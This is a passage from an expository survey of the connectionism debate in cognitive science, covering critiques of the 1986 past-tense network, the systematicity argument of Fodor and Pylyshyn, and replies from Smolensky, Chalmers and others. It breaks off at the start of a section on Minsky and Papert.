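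Pinker and Prince thought the obvious repair, adding units for meaning, would not work because meaning does not predict a verb's past tense. "Hit", "strike" and "slap" mean much the same but form their past tenses in three different ways, while "stand" and "understand" have little in common in meaning but follow the same pattern. The relevant difference between "ring" and "wring" is just that they are different words, and the model did not represent words as such.

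### No place for "any verb"

The rule "add -ed to the stem" contains a variable, the stem, so it works on any verb. A person who knows the rule can apply it to a verb that sounds unlike any they have heard. The network had only associations between particular features of sound and particular endings. It had no rule to apply when a new verb shared too few features with the training verbs, or shared them with verbs that formed their past tenses in different ways.

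The natural test of the network was the 72 regular verbs among the 86 verbs it had never seen. Its output was a set of active features that almost never matched a word exactly, so for most of the project the program scored a short list of candidates, such as "gave", "gived" and "gaved", by how well each fitted the features. This was easier than producing a word without a list. The program searched freely among strings of sounds only for the unseen verbs, which took 28 hours of computing. Doing this throughout training would have taken over three years. Any string that scored above 0.2 counted as a response, so one verb could have several.

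| Responses above 0.2 | Number of verbs |
| --- | --- |
| The correct form only | 48 |
| The correct form and at least one wrong one | 12 |
| Wrong forms only | 6 |
| None | 6 |

Rumelhart and McClelland counted 60 of the 72 verbs as having the correct form among the model's responses. Pinker and Prince counted 20 verbs, or 28 percent, as seriously wrong. (Their lists include "smoke" twice, so there seem to have been 19.) These included the six verbs for which the model gave no response, among them "jump" and "pump". For each of the others, the model gave at least one response that no adult would give, such as "membled" for "mailed", "toureder" for "toured" and "typeded" for "typed".

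The famous "membled" is a little unfair to the network, because "mailed" was also above the threshold for "mail". Rumelhart and McClelland noted that most of the strangest responses only just reached the threshold, and that Berko's young children had given the regular form of an invented verb only 51 percent of the time. But adults do not hesitate over the past tense of "jump". Even on the generous count, the network had no correct answer for one regular verb in six, after about 200 passes through 336 others. Its failure on such ordinary verbs is the critique's best evidence that it had not learned the regular pattern as a general one.

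### Where the childlike errors came from

The most damaging objection concerned the model's greatest success. In the first ten cycles, two verbs in ten were regular. On the eleventh, the proportion jumped to 336 in 420, or 80 percent, and the network began to produce "gived" at exactly that point. Rumelhart and McClelland had been open about this. They argued that children learn the most common verbs first, and that their vocabulary then grows so fast that they learn many regular verbs almost at once.

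Pinker and Prince checked this against records of three children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah, whose speech the psychologist Roger Brown had sampled at five stages of development. About half of the verbs that each child used were regular, and the proportion hardly changed before the errors began or as they did. Samples of 713 utterances will have missed many of the rarer verbs, which are mostly regular, so the true proportion may have been higher, but it is hard to see how it could have risen from 20 percent to 80. Children make similar errors with plural nouns, even though only 4 of the 25 most common English nouns for countable things are irregular, which leaves no room for a late, sharp rise in the proportion of regular plurals. Adam said "feet" nine times before he first said "foots", at three years and nine months.

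Pinker and Prince propose instead that young children first store "go" and "went" as separate words. Children start overusing "-ed" once they realize that "went" is the past tense of "go", because they then have pairs of present and past forms to learn from.

Errors like "ated" also have a different source in children. The network produced them by blending "ate" with "eated". Children also say "wenting" and "Can you broke those?", which suggests that they mistake the past form for the stem and inflect it correctly. When the psychologist Stan Kuczaj gave children the stem first, in a sentence about what someone will do, such errors almost disappeared.

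Matching children's errors would have been weak evidence for networks anyway, because a system of rules can match them too. Pinker and Prince sketched one that proposes a rule for every pair of forms it hears and strengthens a rule each time another verb fits. A rule's score is how closely it fits the verb, multiplied by the number of verbs that support it. After "speak" and "spoke", the system has a narrow rule that fits "speak" very well (0.75, say) but has only one supporting verb, so it scores 0.75. The rule that adds a t fits less closely (0.2) but gains support from each new regular verb. With two supporting verbs it scores 0.4, and "spoke" wins. With four it scores 0.8, and the child says "speaked". Pinker and Prince did not believe that children learn this way, but the example shows that the rise and fall of "goed" follows from competition between patterns of different strengths,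 which can happen in both networks and rule systems.

### Which faults belonged to networks in general

Researchers could change the sound code, the training schedule and the single layer of weights without giving up connectionism. The single layer made the network go from stem to past tense in one step. Linguists use several steps because the same sound pattern appears outside the past tense. The regular ending sounds like t in "walked", d in "jogged" and a separate syllable in "patted", and the same three forms appear in "hooked", "horned" and "one-handed", which are not past tenses. Plurals and possessives choose among three forms of -s in a parallel way. Linguists can state the pattern once, as a rule about how English words end. A set of one-step networks, one for each ending, would have to learn it about ten times, and it would be a coincidence if they agreed.

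Pinker and Prince thought other faults would affect any network that represents a thing only as a set of features. Such a network cannot represent two things with the same features as distinct individuals, and it has no variable that covers a class of things regardless of their features. A learner that picks up every correlation in its data will also pick up some that people ignore.

Pinker and Prince had an answer for anyone who proposed adding hidden layers. Rumelhart and McClelland's conclusions rested on the network they had, and a better one that nobody had built could not support them. If someone did build it, it might turn out to be a system of rules implemented in units, which is the implementational position. Pinker and Prince's argument could be tested, although it might seem irrefutable because any successful network could be said to contain rules. If the network works because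 its designers gave it a structure taken from linguistics, then linguistics explains it. If the structure follows from ordinary facts about units and training, the eliminative claim is right.

Researchers soon tried to repair the model. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman, in *U-Shaped Learning and Frequency Effects in a Multi-Layered Perceptron* (1991), used backpropagation to train networks with a hidden layer on an artificial language with several English-like kinds of past tense. The networks got individual verbs right, then wrong, then right again, without any sudden change in the training list. This removed the objection about the jump from 20 to 80 percent, though the networks showed many small relapses at different times rather than one general slump. Brian MacWhinney and Jared Leinbach, in *Implementations Are Not Conceptualizations* (1991), replaced the code of triples, used more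 verbs with realistic frequencies, and handled words that sound alike. Their network did not reproduce the early period in which children get irregular verbs right.

In 1999, Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg published a model with a unit for each word in its vocabulary. It could produce a past tense from the word's unit as well as from its sound. A network like that can give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses even though they sound the same. But this repair adds something very close to what the critics had said was missing, a symbol for the word itself.

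### Words and rules

Pinker later developed his own theory, words and rules, which kept a rule for regular verbs but accepted something like a network for irregular ones. McClelland and Patterson, who oppose the theory, describe it in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*. A speaker who needs a past tense first searches memory for an irregular form, and if there isn't one to block the rule, the rule adds the regular ending to any stem. Memory works by association, much as a network does, which is why people sometimes say "brang", or offer "splung" as the past tense of the invented verb "spling".

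The two sides debated in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2002. Pinker and Michael Ullman connected the theory to the brain, assigning irregular forms to the memory system for facts and the rule to the system for skills. McClelland and Patterson answered that three predictions of the theory fail: that children acquire the rule suddenly, that the rule applies in the same way to every verb, and that brain damage can disable the rule alone.

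Pinker's side had cited Adam as evidence that children acquire the past-tense rule suddenly. His first error like "goed" came in a three-month period when his use of the regular ending, where it was required, rose from 0 to 100 percent. But the 100 percent came from eight verbs. The same data show a rise from 24 to 44 percent over six months, and they suggest gradual learning over about a year for all three of Brown's children. A reanalysis by James Hoeffner made the process look even more gradual. This is convincing evidence that children come to use the ending gradually, but a child could acquire a rule suddenly and still take months to use it reliably.

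The evidence against uniformity is stronger. Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes found that adults like a regular past tense better when the invented verb resembles a group of real verbs that are all regular. For instance, over 300 English verbs end in a sound like the "sh" of "rush" or the "f" of "laugh", and all of them take -ed. A rule that ignores the contents of the stem should not produce this preference. Meaning also affects which past tense people choose. When Michael Ramscar gave people the invented verb "frink", they tended to say "frank" if the story around it suggested drinking, and said "frinked" more often if it suggested blinking.

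The German plural had seemed the best case for the rule. Only a small fraction of German nouns take -s, yet Pinker and his colleagues argued that speakers use it whenever they can't form a plural from memory. A network follows the most common pattern, so a rare default ending would be hard to explain with one. When Ulrike Hahn and Ramin Nakisa tested the cases where -s was supposed to be automatic, they found it nearly uniform only for surnames. Two members of the Mann family are "Manns", for example, but with first names, two girls called Ulrike can be "Ulriken".

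Ullman had described a brain-damaged patient who produced 69 percent of irregular past forms correctly, but only 20 percent of regular ones and 5 percent of those for invented verbs. The patient seemed to have lost the rule for regular verbs but kept the memorized irregular forms. McClelland and Patterson noticed that the regular forms in the test ended in longer clusters of consonants, which are harder to say. With colleagues, they found ten patients who also did better on irregular verbs, with 37 percent correct against 20 percent for regular ones. When both kinds of verb were equally hard to pronounce, the scores were 26 percent for irregular and 29 percent for regular. The patients still did better on irregular forms when reading aloud (41 percent to 27), which the researchers attributed to words like "ground" and "rose" that also name concrete things. This explanation may be right, but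 they proposed it after seeing the results.

They also made a positive case, perhaps the best argument in the exchange, that irregular verbs have much in common with regular ones. "Kept" adds the regular t and changes only the vowel. Of 181 irregular verbs, 59 percent have past forms that end in t or d, and nearly all the rest keep their consonants, as "sang" does. A network that uses the same weights for regular and irregular verbs produces most of "kept" from what it learned on regular verbs. If memory and the rule are separate, and only one of them supplies each form, this resemblance doesn't help produce the past tense.

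McClelland and Patterson conceded that experiments might be unable to distinguish a network from rules with graded strengths that are sensitive to sound and meaning. Their evidence counts against Pinker's all-or-nothing rule, but it does not show that people have no rules, and it leaves verbs derived from nouns in dispute. Ramscar's subjects chose "flied" or "flew" by meaning, regardless of whether they thought the verb came from a noun, which is the reverse of what Pinker and Prince had claimed.

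### Modern networks and invented words

Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell revisited the question in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018), using the kind of network that then dominated machine translation. One part processes the sounds of the stem in order, and another produces the past tense one sound at a time. Because the network keeps the order, it can distinguish *albal* from *albalbal*. Trained on most of a list of about 4,000 English verbs, it learned nearly all of them and gave the correct past tense for almost every regular verb it had not seen, which showed that "membled" was a fault of the 1986 model and not of neural networks in general.

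This does not prove that the network has a variable for "any verb". Four thousand verbs include almost every English word ending, so a new verb is seldom very different from the old ones. A better test needs items from outside the range of training. The objection about unnatural rules also still applies, because such a network can learn to spell words backward if trained to.

Kirov and Cotterell also reported that their network's preferences among past forms of invented verbs agreed fairly well with people's. In *Are We There Yet?* (2019), Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater trained the same network repeatedly from different random starting weights and found that the agreement varied a good deal between runs. When they combined the runs, treating each as a participant in an experiment, the results fit human judgments less well than Albright and Hayes's older model did, which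 uses graded rules. Pinker and Prince had asked for a model that both mastered English verbs and generalized as English speakers do. The network met the first requirement but did not quite meet the second.

Large language models learn the past tense from ordinary text, without being given pairs of stems and past forms. In *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (2023), Leonie Weissweiler and colleagues tested that year's ChatGPT on invented words in four languages, including English verbs, and it did much worse than purpose-built systems. Later models have long since replaced that version, so its score is little evidence of what language models can do in 2026.

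In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-J turns invented adjectives into nouns, where English allows both "-ity" and "-ness". They fitted two simpler models to the text that GPT-J had learned from, one that extracts rules and one that compares a new word with stored examples. Both predicted GPT-J's choices equally well where English is consistent, but the model that used stored examples did much better where English varies. The frequency of individual words also affected GPT-J, even on the regular patterns. Rumelhart and McClelland thought people treat verbs this way, while Pinker's rule excludes this kind of influence.

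## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity

Most of the faults that Pinker and Prince found were specific to one model, and later networks avoided several of them. In the same 1988 volume of the journal *Cognition*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Their argument was more general, meant to apply to every network, whatever its design or training. They started from what they considered obvious facts about thinking, without reporting any experiments, and concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network.

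Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion concerns the mind at the level of thoughts, where its states represent things in the world. They accepted that the brain is a network of neurons. A VAX computer, they pointed out, is also a network of elements that switch when enough excitation reaches them, but it works as an ordinary symbolic machine. They also left open whether the mind contains explicit rules, the question that had divided the two sides over "goed", because a classical machine can have its whole program wired in. It must still have data with parts, and operations that depend on how the parts are arranged.

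### Productivity, systematicity and inferential coherence

A capacity is productive if it has no upper limit. English has no longest sentence, because a speaker can always add another clause, as in "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". Everyone gives up at some point, but people manage longer sentences with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that the limit lies in memory and attention rather than in their knowledge of English. Rumelhart and McClelland were unconvinced and pointed to "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical but almost impossible to follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that other nested sentences are easy, and that a theory has to explain the easy ones. But the argument from productivity depends on imagining a speaker with unlimited memory, and a connectionist can reject that idealization, so Fodor and Pylyshyn rested their case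 on the more modest claim that thought is systematic.

Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by comparing a speaker with someone who has memorized a phrase book. The phrase-book learner may know how to say that the hotel is behind the station but not that the station is behind the hotel, because each phrase is a separate item. A native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" always understands "the girl loves John" too. Vocabulary is an exception, since it is learned piece by piece, and a speaker can know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, then thought is systematic as well. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the claim to animals. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They cited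 no experiments for this and said only that they were prepared to bet on it.

Inferential coherence is the same idea applied to reasoning. P follows from "P and Q and R" and also from "P and Q", and people who can draw one of these inferences can draw the other. Nobody can infer that Ann left from "Ann and Bob left" and from "Ann and Bob and Carl and Dora left" but be unable to infer it from "Ann and Bob and Carl left".

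### The argument step by step

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two imaginary machines that infer A from "A&B". The classical machine writes P whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears on its tape. The expression "A&B" contains "A" as a part, and the same operation also infers C from "C&D". The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" connected to a node labelled "A", so that activity in the first causes activity in the second. The "A&B" node does not have parts as its label does, and the machine would run the same way if someone swapped the labels. To infer C from "C&D", it needs two more nodes and another connection, and nothing about the existing ones ensures that it will have them.

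Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Whoever can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John.
2. This is too regular to be an accident, so a theory of the mind's basic design must explain it.
3. Structured symbols explain it. If the thought that John loves Mary consists of symbols for John, loving and Mary in a certain arrangement, anyone who can form it already has everything needed to form the other.
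4. Networks as such do not explain it, because activation is the only relation between their nodes, and a network may have a node for one of these thoughts and none for the other.
5. The mind is therefore a system of structured symbols, and a network can at best be the machinery that runs it.

Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, reads the systematicity argument as an inference to the best explanation. He illustrates it with a mind that has a single unstructured symbol for each thought, say a heart for "John loves Mary" and a club for "Mary loves John". If this mind lost the heart, there would be no reason to expect it to lose the club too, whereas a mind that builds both thoughts from a symbol for Mary would lose both if it lost that symbol. Structured symbols also explain, without further assumptions, why the thoughts that come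 together are about the same people and the same relation. Being able to think that John loves Mary does not, for example, bring with it the ability to think that the cat is on the mat.

A connectionist of 1988 would have answered that real models use distributed representations, and that a pattern over many units does have parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn denied that these were the right kind of parts. The pattern for "cup" may include a unit for having a handle, but that unit represents a property of cups and is not part of the thought in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary".

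They also considered Hinton's suggestion of units that combine a person with a role, such as John-as-subject and Mary-as-object. This handles a single sentence but fails with two. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" both turn on the units for John and Bill as subjects, Mary and Sally as objects, and loving and hating. More specific units, such as one for being the lover of Mary, would distinguish the two, but then the network would need about as many units as English has sentences. The scheme would still leave systematicity unexplained, because Mary-as-subject and Mary-as-object are unrelated units that merely have similar names.

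### What the architecture guarantees

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be systematic, since an engineer could add a node for "b loves a" whenever there is a node for "a loves b". They also agreed that one can build a symbol-processing computer out of connectionist units. They objected that the rule for adding nodes would come from the engineer. In their view, nature somehow produces only systematic minds, and a theory of the mind has to include whatever ensures this.

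Phillips (2007), reviewing Kenneth Aizawa's *The Systematicity Arguments*, compares Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning to a survey of pocket money. If dozens of people are all carrying a multiple of five cents, the natural conclusion is that the smallest coin is worth five cents. People in a country with one-cent coins could all happen to be carrying multiples of five, but that possibility would not explain why they do.

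The two sides often addressed different questions. Connectionists built networks that handled new combinations of words and presented these networks as refutations of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Critics replied that one systematic network shows only that such networks are possible, which they had already conceded.

### How systematic are language and thought?

Some critics deny the argument's premise that language is systematic at all. Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, argues that if it were, one could replace a word with another of the same kind and still have a sentence. But English allows "John put his gear down" and not "John stowed his gear down". It allows "Alice showed Martha the book" and not "Alice described Martha the book", and "the men each read the book" but not "the men every read the book". Johnson finds similar failures among nouns, adjectives,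 connectives and pronouns. A defender could assign "show" and "describe" to different kinds, but if the only reason is that they can't replace each other, the claim that language is systematic becomes true by definition.

These examples show that "language is systematic" is a much less precise statement than Fodor and Pylyshyn's readers had assumed. They are weaker evidence against the claim that thought is systematic, although Johnson considers that claim at least as doubtful. "Alice described Martha the book" is bad English, but its meaning is clear, so whatever rules out the sentence does not prevent anyone from having the thought.

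Aizawa accepts that systematicity is patchy. A person who has never heard of Mary may be able to think that John loves himself but not that John loves Mary. Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that it was uncertain how systematic languages are. Fodor had also written in 1987 that even a little systematicity would be a problem for rival theories, since they are compatible with none. On this reading, the task is to explain why thought is as systematic as it is. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, also defends the claim and holds that connectionism must meet the challenge to be a real alternative.

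Others have called systematicity a myth because Fodor supported it with everyday examples and no studies. Aizawa answers that the support came from the linguistics of the 1960s. Noam Chomsky, Fodor and others had stressed that people who have heard a limited sample of sentences can immediately understand an enormous number of new ones. That is good evidence about people who speak a language, but weak evidence about animals, for which Fodor and Pylyshyn had only their bet.

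### A symbol system with gaps

Although Aizawa is sympathetic to Fodor, he argued in the book that Phillips reviewed that symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) describes his counterexample, a machine with symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loving, hating and fearing. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the three in reverse. The machine is fully compositional, because each sentence consists of meaningful parts that, with their order, determine its meaning. Yet it is not systematic, because it can represent John's loving Mary but not Mary's loving John.

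Adding recursion lets the machine build sentences out of sentences, which guarantees that if it can represent a sentence, it can also represent its negation, and the negation of that. But recursion does not guarantee that the machine can represent the same sentence with its names swapped. That requires a further assumption, that the grammar allows any name in either position. Connectionists can add an assumption of their own, but Aizawa's standard allows neither.

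Aizawa takes this standard from the history of astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear far from the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the center, could fit this into his system only by assuming that the two planets' motions were tied to the Sun's, which nothing else in the system required. In Copernicus's system their orbits lie inside the Earth's, so they can never appear far from the Sun. Aizawa wants an explanation of systematicity like Copernicus's, and finds that neither side has one. Phillips suspects that the standard may be at fault, since astronomy's way of explaining may not suit the study of the mind.

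Fodor and Pylyshyn still have an advantage, though a smaller one than they claimed. A grammar with one class of names and one rule for combining them with verbs is the simplest way to generate any of these sentences, and it generates all of them. Aizawa's gaps require a more complicated grammar. Systematicity is therefore the natural result of using symbols, but not a necessary one. If a natural result is enough to explain systematicity, connectionists may offer the same kind of explanation, provided they can show that ordinary training usually produces systematic networks. Only experiments can settle whether it does.

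Eponon and colleagues use Aizawa's argument to criticize current AI. They regard techniques such as having a model write out its reasoning as additions like Ptolemy's, which correct for an architecture that permits systematicity without guaranteeing it. That may be a fair description of how the techniques relate to the theory, but it does not follow that the systems will fail. Such an architecture may still produce a great deal of systematic behavior.

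### Smolensky's tensor products

Fodor and Pylyshyn had written that nobody had shown how a network could perform the functions of structured symbols without becoming a classical machine. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist then at the University of Colorado, offered a way in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), work that began as a reply to them. In what he called his subsymbolic view, a network uses a pattern over many units to represent what a classical theory treats as one symbol, such as "coffee", and each unit stands for something finer than a word. Precise laws apply to the units, and the laws of symbols approximate those laws. But Smolensky also thought that connectionists who ignored symbolic structure would never get beyond simple tasks and, most obviously, would fail to explain language.

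The basic difficulty is variable binding, which means temporarily tying an item to a role. NETtalk had solved it crudely by giving each letter position its own input units. Smolensky wanted to spread both items and roles over the same units.

Suppose, for example, that a network codes John as (2, 1) and Mary as (1, 3), and represents a sentence by adding the codes for the people in it. If we ignore the verb, which is the same in both sentences, "John loves Mary" becomes (2, 1) + (1, 3) = (3, 4). "Mary loves John" also becomes (3, 4), so the sum doesn't show who loves whom.

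Now give the roles codes as well: (1, 1) for the lover and (1, −1) for the loved. Multiply each number in a person's code by each number in the code for that person's role. This is the tensor product, written ⊗, and it turns two pairs of numbers into four products, one for each of four units. Then add the results for the two people:

"John loves Mary" = John ⊗ lover + Mary ⊗ loved

"Mary loves John" = Mary ⊗ lover + John ⊗ loved

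| Unit | John as lover | Mary as loved | "John loves Mary" | Mary as lover | John as loved | "Mary loves John" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (1st number of name × 1st of role) | 2 | 1 | **3** | 1 | 2 | **3** |
| 2 (1st × 2nd) | 2 | −1 | **1** | 1 | −2 | **−1** |
| 3 (2nd × 1st) | 1 | 3 | **4** | 3 | 1 | **4** |
| 4 (2nd × 2nd) | 1 | −3 | **−2** | 3 | −1 | **2** |

The two sentences have different codes, (3, 1, 4, −2) and (3, −1, 4, 2), although every unit takes part in coding both people and both roles. The code also preserves who did what. We can find the lover in "John loves Mary" by multiplying the values of units 1 and 2 by the lover role's numbers, (1, 1), and adding the results, which gives 3 + 1 = 4. Doing the same with units 3 and 4 gives 4 − 2 = 2. Half of (4, 2) is (2, 1), which is John. Repeating these steps with the loved role's numbers, (1, −1), gives 3 −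 1 = 2 and 4 + 2 = 6, and half of (2, 6) is (1, 3), which is Mary. The recovery is exact because the two role codes are at right angles to each other (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0).

Multiplying a code of n numbers by a code of m numbers gives n × m products. A whole structure is represented by multiplying the code for each part by the code for its role and adding the results. The sum can itself fill a role in a larger structure, so the method extends to phrases inside phrases. The parts can be recovered exactly as long as the structure stays within the network's capacity, and accuracy declines gradually beyond that.

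This approach improves on the machines that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized. Once a network has codes for the two people and the two roles, the same four units can hold either sentence, so nobody needs to add a second node by hand. The approach also avoids the mix-up over John, Mary, Bill and Sally, since a whole sentence can fill a role in a larger one.

### The dilemma

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, first published in 1990, that Smolensky's solution did not work. One objection was that the parts of a representation are not present in the network. When a classical machine writes "John loves Mary", it also writes "John", and that symbol can affect what the machine does next. In the example above, the units hold 3, 1, 4 and −2. The pattern for John as lover (2, 2, 1 and 1) appears only in the arithmetic, so it isn't present in the network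 and can't affect what the network does.

In a passage that Chalmers quotes, they also repeated their point that connectionism does not guarantee systematicity. Smolensky could wire a network to represent "a loves b" only if it also represents "b loves a", but he could just as easily wire it to represent "a loves b" only if it represents something unrelated, such as the last of the Mohicans. Because his theory allows either wiring, they argued, it does not meet the challenge of explaining "how systematicity could be necessary".

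The two objections form a dilemma. If a network extracts the parts, puts them on separate units and operates on them, it does what a classical machine does, and the connectionist has only described the hardware. If it never does so, Fodor and McLaughlin see nothing in it that could explain why thought is systematic. Fodor renewed the attack in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), after Smolensky announced that the problem was solved in principle. Fodor describes Smolensky's mental representations as patterns of activity that encode the tree structures of classical theory.

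Smolensky denied that he was merely implementing symbols. He wrote that a network that implemented a symbolic program would be faster and survive more damage, but would be just as brittle as the program. He wanted the structure of a sentence to be present in the network while the processing remained connectionist, with many weak constraints acting on all the units at once. This puts him close to the revisionist position that Pinker and Prince had described.

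Smolensky thought that the pattern for "coffee" would differ according to whether the coffee was in a can, a tree or a man. Fodor and Pylyshyn questioned whether ordinary inferences would still work if meanings varied with context. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris, but this follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. If its meanings are merely similar, the conclusion is not guaranteed. Smolensky would need to show that his patterns vary little enough for such reasoning to work.

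### A network that never unpacks the sentence

In *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993), the philosopher David Chalmers tried to escape the dilemma by experiment. He trained a network to turn active sentences such as "John loves Michael" into passives such as "Michael is loved by John". The subject, verb and object each had five options, which makes 125 sentences of each type.

The first step was to compress each sentence into a pattern over 13 units, using a method devised by Jordan Pollack. A network takes three patterns of 13 numbers, passes them through a hidden layer of only 13 units, and learns to reproduce all three at the output. The hidden pattern must contain enough information to rebuild the three inputs, so it can stand for all three, even though no unit or group of units is reserved for John. It can also be one of the three inputs on a later pass, so the method can encode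 phrases within sentences.

Chalmers then trained a second network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, on 75 sentence pairs to turn the compressed active sentence directly into the compressed passive one. For the other 50 active sentences, its output decoded to the correct passive every time. It did equally well from passive to active. It made these transformations without extracting "John" or "Michael" at any point between input and output.

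This result answers the objection that only explicit parts can affect what happens next, because the structure in the compressed pattern plainly affected the output. The evidence for systematicity is weaker. The compressing network had already learned all 250 sentences, including the ones Chalmers used for testing, so only the step from active to passive was new. Chalmers also chose the 75 training sentences at random from 125, so every name had almost certainly appeared in every position during training. He did not offer the model as an account of learning, and noted that people do not need to hear more than half of all possible sentences before they can form a passive.

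Chalmers also found a gap in the original argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn had examined networks with one unit per concept and then said that distributed representations would make no difference. But a network that implements a symbolic computer has distributed representations, and everyone agrees that it can have structured thoughts. An argument against all distributed networks would wrongly rule this one out. Chalmers compares Fodor and Pylyshyn to a scientist who proves that life could not arise on any planet and then makes an exception for Earth, because everyone knows there is life here. Whatever exempts Earth may exempt other planets too. This is a good objection to the claim that networks *cannot* have structured thoughts. It does not affect the more careful claim that being a network does not *explain* them, which could be true however many networks were systematic.

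Chalmers replied that a human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. He thought Fodor and McLaughlin should have asked whether a mind of the right kind develops under all normal conditions. A complete theory, he argued, would identify a property that makes networks systematic and then show that development reliably produces it. In his view, connectionists had done the first but not the second, because so little was known about development. Aizawa regards such a property as an ad hoc addition, like Ptolemy's, unless the theory itself leads one to expect it.

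Neither side persuaded the other. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994) wrote in *On being systematically connectionist* that they knew of no major classicist who had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity. Hadley, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, observed that if Fodor and McLaughlin's demand for necessity was legitimate, probably no existing network could satisfy it. In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, Lormand agreed with connectionists that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but held that its conclusion survives the counterexamples of Smolensky and Chalmers.

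### Would implementation be a defeat?

In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990), Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford accepted one side of the dilemma, that connectionism is a theory of implementation, but denied that psychologists could therefore ignore it. That conclusion follows only if one can describe thinking completely without mentioning the machinery. They also pointed out that connectionists had been building networks with structured representations since 1981, so structure could not be what divided the two camps.

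Their simplest example is addition. One correct method is to repeatedly take 1 from the second number and add 1 to the first until the second reaches zero. Adding a million to a million this way takes a million rounds. Most people do the sum in about a second, which gives neurons time for only a hundred or so steps. Neurons are therefore too slow for people to add this way, even though the method always gives the right answer.

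Everyday reasoning is a harder case. Someone who sees Fred walk past the window at nine each morning infers that he is going to buy a newspaper. The inference fails if it is Christmas Day, if someone is mugging him, or if he is already reading the paper. A theory based on explicit rules has to list such exceptions, which are endless. In a network with distributed representations, learning about similar cases automatically affects the response to a new one, as with the apes and onions. Chater and Oaksford admitted that this was only suggestive. But if the idea is right, an important part of human reasoning depends on the implementation.

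Chalmers made a related point with two imaginary behaviorists who tell the first cognitive psychologists that any theory of the mind must explain conditioning, and that a theory which does so merely implements behaviorism. Conditioning is real, but it is only part of what minds do. Combining ideas into structured thoughts is also only a part, and perception, memory and the control of movement may need different explanations. Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma is thus most serious for an eliminative connectionist. A connectionist who expects to find symbols in language and reasoning, and wants to know how they arise and where they break down, can accept the conclusion and keep studying those questions.

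### What evidence could bear on the argument

Most researchers who have since tried to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn have tested how networks behave. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) object in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that the original argument was about representations. A system behaves systematically if it responds correctly to new combinations of familiar parts, and it has systematic representations if its internal states are built from reusable parts. Correct responses are evidence of such states only if nothing simpler could have produced them.

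Psychologists learned this from experiments on animals. In one task, an animal sees two matching shapes and must pick another matching pair over a mismatched one. Success seemed to show that the animal grasped the relation "same". Researchers later found that some animals were responding to how varied a set of items was, which gives the right answer without comparing one item with another.

For tests of language, Vegner and colleagues use three levels that Hadley proposed in 1994. A system is weakly systematic if it can handle new sentences in which every word is in a position where it appeared in training. It is quasi-systematic if it can also do this with clauses inside clauses. It is strongly systematic if it can handle words in positions where they never appeared in training, such as "Mary" in "Mary loves John" when Mary has only appeared as the one who is loved. Chalmers's network almost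 certainly showed only the weak kind. Hadley considered the strong kind closest to what people do, and many later tests, including Lake and Baroni's, try to measure it, with varying success.

If a network passed a test that requires strong systematicity, Fodor and Pylyshyn would predict that it has structured representations. Researchers could check this by examining its internal states. For example, they could look for a pattern for Mary that recurs whether she loves or is loved, then replace it with the pattern for Jane to see whether the network's answers change to match. If they found no structured representations in a strongly systematic network, this would refute the claim that only structured symbols can explain systematicity. Vegner and colleagues say this would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

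A failure is harder to interpret, because the network may lack structured representations, or it may have them in one part while another part prevents it from using them. Developmental psychologists face the same difficulty when a baby does not look for a hidden toy. The baby may not know that the toy still exists, or may just not be interested.

Even a clear result for one network would not show what the architecture guarantees. Researchers would have to train many networks from different starting weights and on different examples, and see how often structured representations appear. If they appeared nearly every time without anyone building them in, Fodor and Pylyshyn would have been right that thought needs structured symbols but wrong that connectionism could not explain why minds have them.

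## Minsky, Papert and McCarthy on small demonstrations

The founders of symbolic AI objected that a method can work on a toy problem and be useless on a large one. This was a more practical objection than Fodor and Pylyshyn's, which did not depend on how well any network performed. Minsky and Papert had raised the toy-problem objection against Rosenblatt's machines in 1969, and they raised it against backpropagation in a new prologue and epilogue to the 1988 reissue of *Perceptrons*. John McCarthy of Stanford, who had given artificial intelligence its name, asked instead how a network could represent a relation between two things, or use a fact that someone had just told it.

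### The parity theorem

The machine that Minsky and Papert (1969) analyzed in *Perceptrons* works in two stages. Many small tests each use some points of an image to produce a yes-or-no result. A single threshold unit then combines the results, and learning changes only that unit's weights. The machine's order, as Minsky and Papert defined it, is the largest number of points that any one test uses. A low-order machine is attractive because each test takes little computation.

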